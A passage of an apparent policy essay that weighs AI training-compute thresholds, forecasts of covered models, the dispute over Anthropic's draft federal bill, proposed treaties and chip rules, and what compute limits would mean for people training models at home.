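Training with 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, costs at least about $10 million, which keeps most developers who pose little risk below it for now. But universities have already come close. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. With twice as much data, the model would have crossed the threshold, and the universities would have had to meet the duties for systemic risk unless they convinced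 the European Commission otherwise, even though the model was well behind the best of its time. New York avoids this problem for its universities by exempting academic research.

For developers who publish their models' parameters, the kind of duty matters as much as the threshold that triggers it. They can easily publish a transparency report, but they can't take a model back once people have downloaded it. They therefore couldn't obey an order to restrict access to a model already in use, which is one of the remedies that Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments, suggests for extreme cases.

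A fixed threshold also burdens developers who use older methods. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that an unchanged threshold will keep flagging old, inefficient models. A company that repeated Meta's 2024 training run today would face the European duties for systemic risk, even though its model would be more than two years out of date.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

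The best-known forecast comes from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They counted released models of every kind, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

| Threshold (training FLOP) | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning started with the total compute used for AI work, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip supply and 6.3-fold from the history of training runs, and they admit that the weights are subjective. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions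 they found for 2017 to 2023.

Their figures for 2023 illustrate the last step. The largest training run that year, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models trained with at least a tenth as much compute accounted for 90% of all training compute, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That total could train 24 models at the bottom of the range or only two at the top, so the forecast depends heavily on how many companies can afford to train near the frontier. Kumar and Manning expected the number of such companies to grow.

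The forecast could be wrong in either direction. Epoch's database includes only notable models, so it omits some, especially small ones. But Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that outsiders have been overestimating compute. If other companies have also become more efficient, the forecast of 81 models above the American threshold looks too high.

These are also counts of models, and one company can release many. Sixteen companies with ten models each would nearly reach the median forecast at 10^25. Not every model counted will create legal duties for its developer. Kumar and Manning point out, for example, that European law doesn't apply to a model available only in China and may not apply to image and video generators. Companies that modify other developers' models, however, could increase the number.

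A threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover a much steadier number of models each year than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. The number is stable because the same models would stay within a factor of ten of the largest if every training run became four times as large.

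That would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but it would release models from oversight because a competitor had trained something bigger. At recent growth rates, a model that once matched the leader would drop out of the rule after about 17 months, even though its abilities hadn't changed. A developer also couldn't be sure before training whether the rule would apply, since that would depend on how much compute a rival had secretly used. A fixed threshold eventually covers too many models, but everyone knows where it is.

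### The dispute over Anthropic's proposal

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, independent evaluators would check the leading companies' models, and the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model in a few narrowly defined cases. Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak.

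David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, thought the bill too broad. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he questioned whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He criticised it again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals.

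The factor of 100 is too high for many frontier models. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 50 times the proposed threshold, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models exceed it by less than a factor of ten.

Sacks's point about costs is better, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on the size of the model. Suppose the duties require ten extra staff at $300,000 each, or $3 million a year. That adds 3% to the cost of a $100 million training run but 30% to that of a $10 million one. A start-up could reasonably decide that the smaller run was no longer worth it.

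Anthropic's answer is that such a start-up wouldn't be covered. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer has duties only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test alone is about 20 times the highest price in October 2026 for renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Chen Yuli (2026) of the Chinese business site Huxiu counts only five companies that pass both tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. (The list may be too short, since Amazon and Microsoft also train models of their own.)

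But Sacks was attacking the draft bill, which is a separate document from the framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" but added that it didn't contain everything the company wanted to see in law. The draft therefore probably has the same size tests as the framework, but his statement doesn't confirm this. The published criticism offers little evidence either way, because Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and Stanciuc concentrate on who evaluates models and who can block them.

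If the draft keeps both tests, Sacks is wrong about small firms and independent developers, at least for the next few years. He is right if it has only the compute test, because a start-up with $50 million could cross the threshold.

Even with both tests, a few start-ups might qualify. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful arguably could, now that a competitive frontier model requires billions of dollars in capital. But a start-up that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford ten compliance staff.

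Both sides have something to gain. Sacks invests in young technology companies. Anthropic already has safety staff and evaluation procedures, so new duties would burden it less than a newcomer, as Chen emphasizes. But Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers. It has also raised its suggested revenue cut-off, which would exempt more small developers. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, gave $100 million a year as an example, and the company now recommends $500 million. A company seeking to burden smaller rivals would have had no reason to raise the cut-off.

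### When a travel company fine-tunes a model

Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to dismiss for large companies that only adapt another developer's model. Whether a rule covers them depends on who must count the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose a travel company with $2 billion in yearly revenue wants a chatbot that can rebook flights. It downloads the largest Llama 3 model and fine-tunes it on 500 million tokens of old customer conversations. This takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. At October 2026 prices, renting the chips would cost between $1,300 and $5,900.

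If the original training counts, the travel company has developed a model above 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's framework would cover the company only if it also had $500 million in revenue derived from AI, and it is arguable whether plane tickets sold by a chatbot would count. If they did, the company would have to publish a report every six months on, among other things, the risk that its models would help someone make a biological weapon. More companies would be in this position as more of them sell through chatbots. Most of Silicon Valley could then be covered after all, though for reasons that have little to do with start-ups.

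The obvious remedy, counting only the compute a company adds itself, would leave some powerful products below the thresholds. Suppose a company takes another developer's open-weight model, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to make an agent that finds security flaws in software. The added training would cost between $41 million and $194 million, and the agent might rival the best models on sale. Yet the company's own compute is below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and too little to make it a provider under Europe's one-third rule.

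These two companies are easy to tell apart because the security company added over 30,000 times as much compute as the travel company. A separate threshold for modifications, such as 10^24 FLOP, would cover the security company but not the travel company, which used 1/800 of that amount. The one-third rule fails here mainly because a third of the original model's training compute is still a very large amount.

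Distillation makes a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for modifications less reliable. DeepSeek's student model became strong at competition mathematics after fine-tuning that took about as much compute as the travel company's chatbot. A small amount of added compute therefore suggests low risk only when the training data are also ordinary, which can't be determined by counting operations. Exempting modifications below the threshold would still be much better than treating every company with a customised chatbot as a frontier developer.

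### Export limits on fast computers

The United States had a similar experience in the 1990s, when its export rules restricted sales of fast computers to certain countries, measuring speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in China or Russia, or one above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer there. A 1997 law also required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries.

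In August 1999 Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that designers and students could buy in a shop. Its faster versions exceeded the export limit of 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), so Apple couldn't ship them freely to about 50 countries. Apple used the restriction in an advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks. President Clinton had announced higher limits that July, but part of the change had to wait six months while Congress reviewed it.

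Those limits didn't last either. The government raised the limit for civilian buyers five times in two and a half years, and by early 2002 it stood at 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 figure. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

A similar problem arose in October 2023, when the US government revised its limits on AI chip exports to China. The rule multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that sold for about $1,600, scored roughly 660 × 8, or 5,280, which exceeded the limit of 4,800. The government had foreseen that consumer cards might exceed the limit and offered an easier route to approval for them. Nvidia still released a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scored just below the limit.

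This history supports the critics on one point, because it shows that a limit only supercomputers exceed when lawmakers set it can cover shop-bought machines a few years later. It also shows that manufacturers will design products to fit just below a limit, and AI developers could do the same with training runs.

But export limits applied to the speed of hardware, which improves for every buyer at once. Crossing a training threshold takes more than buying a new computer. It requires paying for a very large calculation, and that barrier falls more slowly. If computing power per dollar went back to doubling every two years, the cheapest run of 10^26 FLOP would still cost about $3 million in ten years. It would take another ten years for the cost to fall to $100,000, which a determined individual might raise.

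The reason for raising the threshold is also weaker than it was for export limits on computers. Once anyone could buy a fast computer in a shop, blocking its export achieved little, so the government lost almost nothing by giving up the limit. But a model trained with 10^25 FLOP doesn't become harmless when such runs become common. New models at that level also keep getting more capable, so a regulator who raised the threshold just to cover fewer of them would exempt increasingly dangerous models.

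### Revenue tests, light duties and updates

Revenue and spending tests handle this problem better than a higher compute threshold, because they can spare small companies even when large training runs become cheap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further, proposing that a company's spending on AI research or compute trigger the rules, with less emphasis on any one model. The drawback of such tests is a sudden jump in costs. A company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million takes on every duty at once, including safety staff, outside evaluators and regular reports. Chen sees this as a cost of entry for latecomers that established companies hardly notice. Phasing in the duties over a year or two would soften the jump, with little loss of safety if the company had to report serious incidents from the start.

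A good defence of California's law as it stands is that its duties are light. For a start-up, the basic duties are a small burden compared with a training run that costs $100 million or more. Reason Foundation worries more about large developers, who have to send the state a summary of their risk assessments every quarter even when nothing has changed. It fears "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real risks, which would waste everyone's time but would not be much of a burden on small developers.

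This defence becomes weaker as the duties become stricter. Heim and Koessler advised pairing stricter duties with a higher threshold, but Anthropic now recommends much stricter duties with a lower one. Its framework includes independent evaluation, regular attempts to break into the developer's own systems, and fines that rise with global revenue. The size tests make that combination fair to small developers. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP without the size tests, Sacks's complaint would be justified.

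Whether a scheduled update happens depends on who has the authority to make it. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush could raise the export limit five times because the president had that authority, subject to review by Congress. California's officials can only recommend a new threshold, and Reason Foundation doubts that they will always persuade the legislature. Anthropic recommends that a federal agency review the size tests at least once a year. But the leaked draft, according to Hashim, gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to decide what counts as a safe model. If the department also lacked the power to change the size tests, Congress would have to correct any mistakes in them.

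The objection that thresholds burden low-risk developers is strongest in Europe. The systemic-risk threshold there is low and has no revenue test, so a start-up with a $10 million training run has to assess and reduce systemic risks under the same article of law as Google. The start-up can try to persuade the Commission that its model is harmless, but that takes lawyers and test results, which Google can afford far more easily.

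## What would compute rules mean for research on a personal computer?

No compute threshold now in force comes close to covering a model that somebody trains from scratch at home. A graphics card that sustains 10^14 FLOP per second performs this much computing in a year:

10^14 FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

At that rate, the card would need about 3,000 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 30,000 years to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

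That is a realistic speed for a good gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, has a top speed of about 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format common in training. Real training runs often achieve 40 to 50% of the top speed. Less precise formats might make the card two to four times as fast, but it would still take more than 700 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

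A year on one card, or 3 × 10^21 FLOP, is enough to do real research. By the six-operations rule, it would train a billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper would take less than five days on the same card, and training the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC puzzles would take about seven weeks, while training GPT-3 would take a century.

Even someone who bought more cards would not reach 10^25 FLOP at home by accident. Reaching it within a year would take about 3,200 cards, which would cost over $6 million at the launch price and draw 1.8 megawatts.

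People who fine-tune other developers' models at home are also well clear of the thresholds. Even for a model that only just counts as general-purpose in Europe, at 10^23 FLOP, reaching the limit in the one-third rule would keep one card busy for more than ten years. The American state laws, on their natural reading, don't treat such a person as a frontier developer either. So the present triggers ask nothing of a person who trains models at home: no registration, no report and no permission. (Other laws may still apply to what that person does with the model.)

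### A draft treaty with three training bands

Stricter proposals come much closer to covering home computers. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of them, Barnett, also catalogued how much compute earlier improvements took. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Superintelligence here means AI much better than people at all mental tasks.

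Their draft combines a ceiling on training with a hardware limit and a ban on some research. The ceiling works in bands:

| Training run (FLOP) | Rule | Time on one card at 10^14 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | Up to 3 years |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval in advance | 3 to 300 years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Over 300 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned | Over 30 years |

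In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over the training code and give officials access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. An accidental crossing does seem unlikely, but a keen hobbyist with four gaming cards could cross it on purpose in under ten months. Two governments would then, in theory, have to visit the hobbyist.

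The hardware limit is 16 H100s or their equivalent, measured by speed or by memory. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. About 40 RTX 5090s would reach the memory limit and use as much electricity as nearly 20 average American homes.

The two limits support each other. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so a banned run would be very slow on an unmonitored cluster just under the size limit.

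A home user's freedom under this treaty would depend on officials not lowering its compute limits. The head of its technical body could change the training thresholds or the cluster size limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues already mention that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

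Another way to enforce a ceiling is to build it into the hardware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that includes tamper-proof caps on a chip's total operations, a global register of chips and quotas on production. They are targeting data centres, and they concede that the hardware changes aren't ready. Still, unlike the laws described so far, a cap inside a chip would prevent even an owner willing to break the rules from exceeding it.

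### Limits on research itself

The draft treaty's research ban would affect a person at home far more than its limits on computing would. The ban covers work that would greatly improve the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it requires. It also covers methods of training across scattered machines and the design of better AI chips. Governments would have to forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal.

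The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the amount that needs approval. The treaty would have let them run the experiments on any machine, but it would have banned the research itself.

Scher and colleagues include this ban because they accept much of the critics' argument. Two-thirds of the improvements in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10^22 FLOP, so researchers could still find more like them under a ceiling alone. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as they assume, the largest safe cluster also shrinks threefold a year. At that pace, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to the speed of a single RTX 5090 within about four years to give the same protection.

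They conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". They propose restricting research to avoid that situation.

They also concede that methods other than deep learning would probably need far less computing, and that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". They therefore want the power to extend the ban to brain-inspired AI and other approaches. An extended ban could cover the kind of research that Byrnes expects to lead to general AI.

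Enforcing the ban would mean keeping track of people. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, checking where they work, placing auditors inside some organisations, and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware, the people the critics have in mind, might escape notice.

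### Plan A and consumer chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a different international deal in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario that the group also recommends and calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, and companies in several countries then scale up slowly and in public. The deal delays superintelligence by ten years. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030 in this scenario, according to the announcement of *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

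Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out the chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell the chips. The chips would eventually contain software that let either government halt them. Data centres that trained AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

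These rules don't apply to phones or laptops. No government could secretly link enough of them to train a frontier model. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers would be just enough to train one.

Perhaps seven billion phones and computers are in use, so the 5% in that estimate is 350 million. If each contributed 10^12 FLOP per second, a hundredth of what the gaming card does, they would perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year, some 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. This rough calculation suggests that the 5% estimate assumes a much larger frontier model, heavy losses from linking so many machines, or both. The estimate concerns present methods, so it offers no reassurance about a new method that works on one card.

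Under the plan, if consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap it and sell permits, which would act as a tax. Manufacturers might instead redesign consumer chips so they couldn't train AI. At present growth rates, Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI sets off an economic boom.

A different part of Plan A, its ban on training new open-weight models after 2030, would probably affect home researchers first, because much home AI research consists of running and adjusting such models. Nobody would search computers for existing models. Companies would have to publish their methods instead of releasing weights, but methods designed for a data centre are of limited use to someone with one graphics card.

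Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban the publication of more efficient methods, whereas the AI Futures Project's Plan A would make it compulsory, so that no company or country could pull ahead in secret. Plan A includes some measures to slow the search for better methods, but anyone with unregistered chips could use whatever the companies published. Plan A's defenders reply that breakthroughs that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare, even though everybody was free to look for them.

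### A ban without a compute threshold

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes a third approach. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence by what it can do and gives no FLOP threshold. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system, and individuals who tried could face up to 20 years in prison.

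The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. He says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

In principle, a definition based on ability closes the gap the critics point to. Someone who built superintelligence on a gaming computer would break the law just as a large company would. But inspectors, who can find a data centre by its power supply, have no comparable way to find such a program in somebody's house. The law might deter the builder, or punish them afterwards, but the authorities would have little chance of intervening in time.

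Read literally, the bill might also outlaw some models that people already use. Its definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. It doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Models that write most of the leading companies' code and help to prove famous theorems arguably already match an average person on many tasks.

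The sponsors presumably mean something far more powerful, and a court might read the definition that way. But with no minimum size, a person who downloaded a strong open-weight model and ran it at home would have to rely on that reading. A higher bar, such as exceeding the best human experts at nearly everything, would remove most of the problem.

### When might one card be enough?

No home computer can train a frontier model today, but the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. Suppose it falls by the same factor every year. How long until somebody could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by running one card for a year? The requirement has to fall from 10^26 to about 3 × 10^21, a factor of roughly 32,000:

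years = log(32,000) / log(yearly factor)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Starting from 10^25 FLOP | Starting from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 10-fold | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |

The 3-fold rate lies within the range that researchers have measured. The 10-fold rate is faster than any of those measurements, but it is worth considering in case AI takes over much of the research. A single card could reproduce the ability of a 10^26 model from the start of 2026 in about 2035 at the 3-fold rate, or as early as the middle of 2030 at the 10-fold rate. If the speed of cards also doubled every two years, the 3-fold case would take about seven years instead of nine.

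The estimated fall from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold, so a fall of this size may have happened before. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain they could explain came from changes that help more at larger scales. Applying the same rate to a single gaming card assumes that future savings will work at every scale, and past gains give little support for that.

Memory is another obstacle. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, and training takes several times as much memory per parameter as running a model does. A model small enough to train comfortably on one card may not be able to hold all the knowledge in a frontier model, however good the training method. Letting it look facts up instead of storing them would help with knowledge but perhaps not with skill.

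Some recent reductions in compute also depend on large models. DeepSeek's small model became good at mathematics by training on answers from a model about 20 times its size. If a compute ceiling stopped companies from training better large models, small models would stop improving in this way, although existing large models' answers would still be available.

The extrapolation could be wrong in the other direction too. Byrnes expects a new method rather than steady efficiency gains, and his guess that one gaming computer could run general AI doesn't depend on these rates. If he is right, the compute required might drop to what a home computer can provide within a few years of the discovery, without a gradual decline beforehand to warn anyone.

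Even on the fast schedule, the home-trained model would be years behind the leading models. Companies with data centres would have used the same savings to build something much stronger, unless a ceiling had stopped them. Some of the home-trained model's abilities may be less dangerous by then, because society may have fixed the software flaws that a 2026 model could find. But human biology won't have changed, so help with designing a virus could be just as dangerous in 2035.

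### Home computers or research

If general AI needs only ordinary hardware, none of these proposals can prevent it without restricting either home computers or the research that would show people how to build it on them.

Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research. Plan A leaves home computers alone for now but keeps the option of taxing or redesigning them. Sanders and Casar would ban the resulting AI wherever it appeared. Their ban doesn't formally choose between restricting research and restricting home computers, but police would still have to watch both to enforce it.

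The dilemma depends on premise 3, that general AI would need only modest computing once somebody had the right method. If training such a system took 10^25 FLOP for the foreseeable future, a ceiling could exempt every home computer and still work. Since estimates range from far below that figure to far above it, nobody can say confidently whether governments face the dilemma.

The dilemma applies to proposals presented as a way to prevent general AI, and the stronger the claim of prevention, the harder the dilemma is to avoid. It isn't an objection to current laws, which aren't presented that way.

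### Are chip rules like drug rules?

Alexander thinks critics who call Plan A an Orwellian dystopia have not looked at how governments regulate other products. (He helped write the AI Futures Project's previous scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge.) He mainly compares the plan to the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories register and submit to inspection, pharmacies have to prove they are secure, and every sale goes into a database. Doctors find these rules very annoying, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and few people feel oppressed by them.

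He argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate than Xanax because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories. He expects the rules to raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year anyway. He also guesses that chip-making, now near the middle of American industries for how irritating its regulations are, would move to the 95th percentile. He reached that figure by combining his own estimate with those of a chip expert and an AI model.

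His other argument is that governments already do much of this. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chip exporters to check their customers' identities and physical security, among other things, and hardly anyone complained. Banks have long had to monitor ordinary payments. He admits three real losses of freedom: heavier regulation of the chip industry, a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware, and the ban on new open-weight models.

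The comparison with medicine works well for data centres but less well for high-end consumer hardware, which many of his readers raised in their objections.

Alexander's reassurance is that an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper device can't contain one. But the legal definition of an AI chip would presumably depend on performance, and the RTX 5090, a gaming card, has about a fifth of an H100's top speed in the same number format. The H100 has a bigger lead in memory and in its connections to other chips, which matter a great deal for large training runs. Still, the best gaming card is much closer to an AI chip than a phone is. Regulators have already faced this problem once, when the RTX 4090, another gaming card, exceeded an export limit.

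One reader of Alexander's essay had built a home computer from old server parts because they were cheap, and worried about having to register the next one. The essay doesn't really answer this concern. Companies replace their AI chips every few years, and students and hobbyists would normally be able to buy the old ones second-hand. If each resale needs permission, many companies may find it simpler to destroy their old chips. That would hurt research on small budgets, even if nobody inspected private homes.

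Others doubted that anyone could make a consumer chip that couldn't train AI. Training mostly involves multiplying grids of numbers, and so do graphics, video editing and a lot of science. A manufacturer can't remove that ability without ruining the chip. But it could make the chip inefficient at large AI jobs by limiting its memory or slowing its links to other chips, and people who only played games might not notice.

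Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming cards. It sold cards with a limiter that roughly halved their mining speed. Within weeks of the first release, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit on one card, and by mid-2022 miners had software that defeated the later versions too. A limit inside the chip would be harder to defeat than one that depends on software, but a government would need it to hold for years against people with much more to gain than the miners had.

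Several readers also feared that the rules would keep spreading. If the law sets a performance limit, manufacturers will sell chips just below it, developers will buy them, and regulators will lower the limit to cover them, bringing it closer to the performance of ordinary computers. The first steps have often happened before, as with Nvidia's slower card for China. The last step is less certain, because the American government raised its export limits when they began to cover desktop computers. But a government afraid of superintelligence might well decide differently.

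### Could strict rules backfire?

Alexander describes how a prohibition can do harm beyond the product it bans. The American ban on cocaine, for example, led to no-knock raids and street searches, and enriched cartels abroad. He argues that chip rules are nothing like this because they concern a few large companies.

That is true of AI chips in data centres, but home computers are more like cocaine than Xanax factories. Hundreds of millions of people own one and use it in private. A government that seriously tried to stop dangerous AI research on them would need informers, searches, or software that monitored what people ran. The analogy that supports a limit on large clusters is therefore a reason not to extend that limit to personal computers.

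Strict rules might also speed up the discovery of methods that need few chips, even though they were meant to prevent it. Developers with all the chips they want have little reason to look for such methods. If they can't get those chips, efficiency becomes the only way to make progress, so more talented people will work on it.

American export rules seem to have both made the Chinese company DeepSeek more inventive and held it back. The rules left it with H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and its engineers designed much of their training system around that weakness. Their efficient model surprised the industry. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's main problem, ahead of money. Nobody can tell how far DeepSeek would have got without the restrictions.

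A ban on research has its own risks, because conscientious researchers would obey it while less cautious ones carried on in secret, where nobody could point out a dangerous mistake. Scher and colleagues think that pushing this work outside respectable careers would slow it a good deal, since most researchers want to obey the law and have a job. Both effects are plausible, so a ban would probably reduce the amount of research and make what remained more dangerous.

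The best reply to all these objections is that a rule doesn't have to close every route to be worth having. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that large language models would lead to general AI in five years if nobody stopped them. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance of somebody finding a method that works on a small computer. With no ceiling, general AI arrives within five years. With a ceiling that blocks only the large-scale route, the chance of still not having it after ten years is

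0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If the ceiling backfires and the extra interest in small-scale methods doubles the yearly chance of general AI to 10%, the chance of reaching ten years without it falls to about 35%. That is much worse than 60%, but people who want more time to prepare would still prefer it to near-certain arrival in five years. If the yearly chance were 30%, the chance of reaching ten years would be under 3%, and the ceiling would achieve very little for the burden it imposes.

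So the disagreement is about how likely the small-scale route is to succeed, and how soon. Anyone who thinks language models will never become general AI will also reject the first assumption, and won't expect a ceiling to delay anything important.

The calculation also doesn't account for who develops general AI first. Without a compute ceiling, the first developer would probably be a large company that governments already watch, whereas a ceiling might make it an unknown person using an untested method. A delay of several years could be worth that risk if people used the time well, but the calculation can't show whether they would.

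### The right to compute

Some American lawmakers have tried to protect private computing before any such limits arrive. In April 2025 Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law. It requires government actions that limit people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest, which is close to the strictest test that American courts apply. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have since proposed their own measures.

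A state rule requiring a licence for gaming cards would probably fail Montana's test, because it would burden thousands of harmless owners to catch a rare dangerous one. A duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP might well pass, because it forbids nothing and affects only a few companies.

The law offers only narrow protection, though. It binds only Montana's state and local governments, and a later legislature could repeal it. Federal law overrides state law, so the Montana statute would be no defence against the Sanders-Casar bill, if passed, or a federal law that carried out a treaty. The statute also protects only lawful purposes, and Congress could make a particular kind of training unlawful.

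### Code as speech

The US Constitution offers stronger protection, mainly for people who publish research. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, but it withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

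Scher and colleagues cite the encryption rules as a precedent for restricting AI research. Those rules are an awkward precedent because the courts were beginning to reject them when the government gave them up. Their better example is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it.

The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information. The episode suggests that a judge may allow censorship when the danger seems great enough, but that it may not work for long.

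A treaty that banned teaching and publishing AI research would meet serious resistance in American courts on free speech grounds. Signing the treaty wouldn't change this, because the Supreme Court has treated constitutional rights as superior to treaties since *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Countries without a comparable guarantee of free speech could enforce the ban more easily, so it might be weakest in the United States.

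These rulings give much less protection to someone who trains a model. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A government could make the same argument about training code, and a stronger one about running it, which looks more like operating a machine than speaking. The First Amendment would probably protect a researcher's right to publish a paper about the missing idea, but the researcher might have no constitutional right to test it.

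## What could be measured instead?

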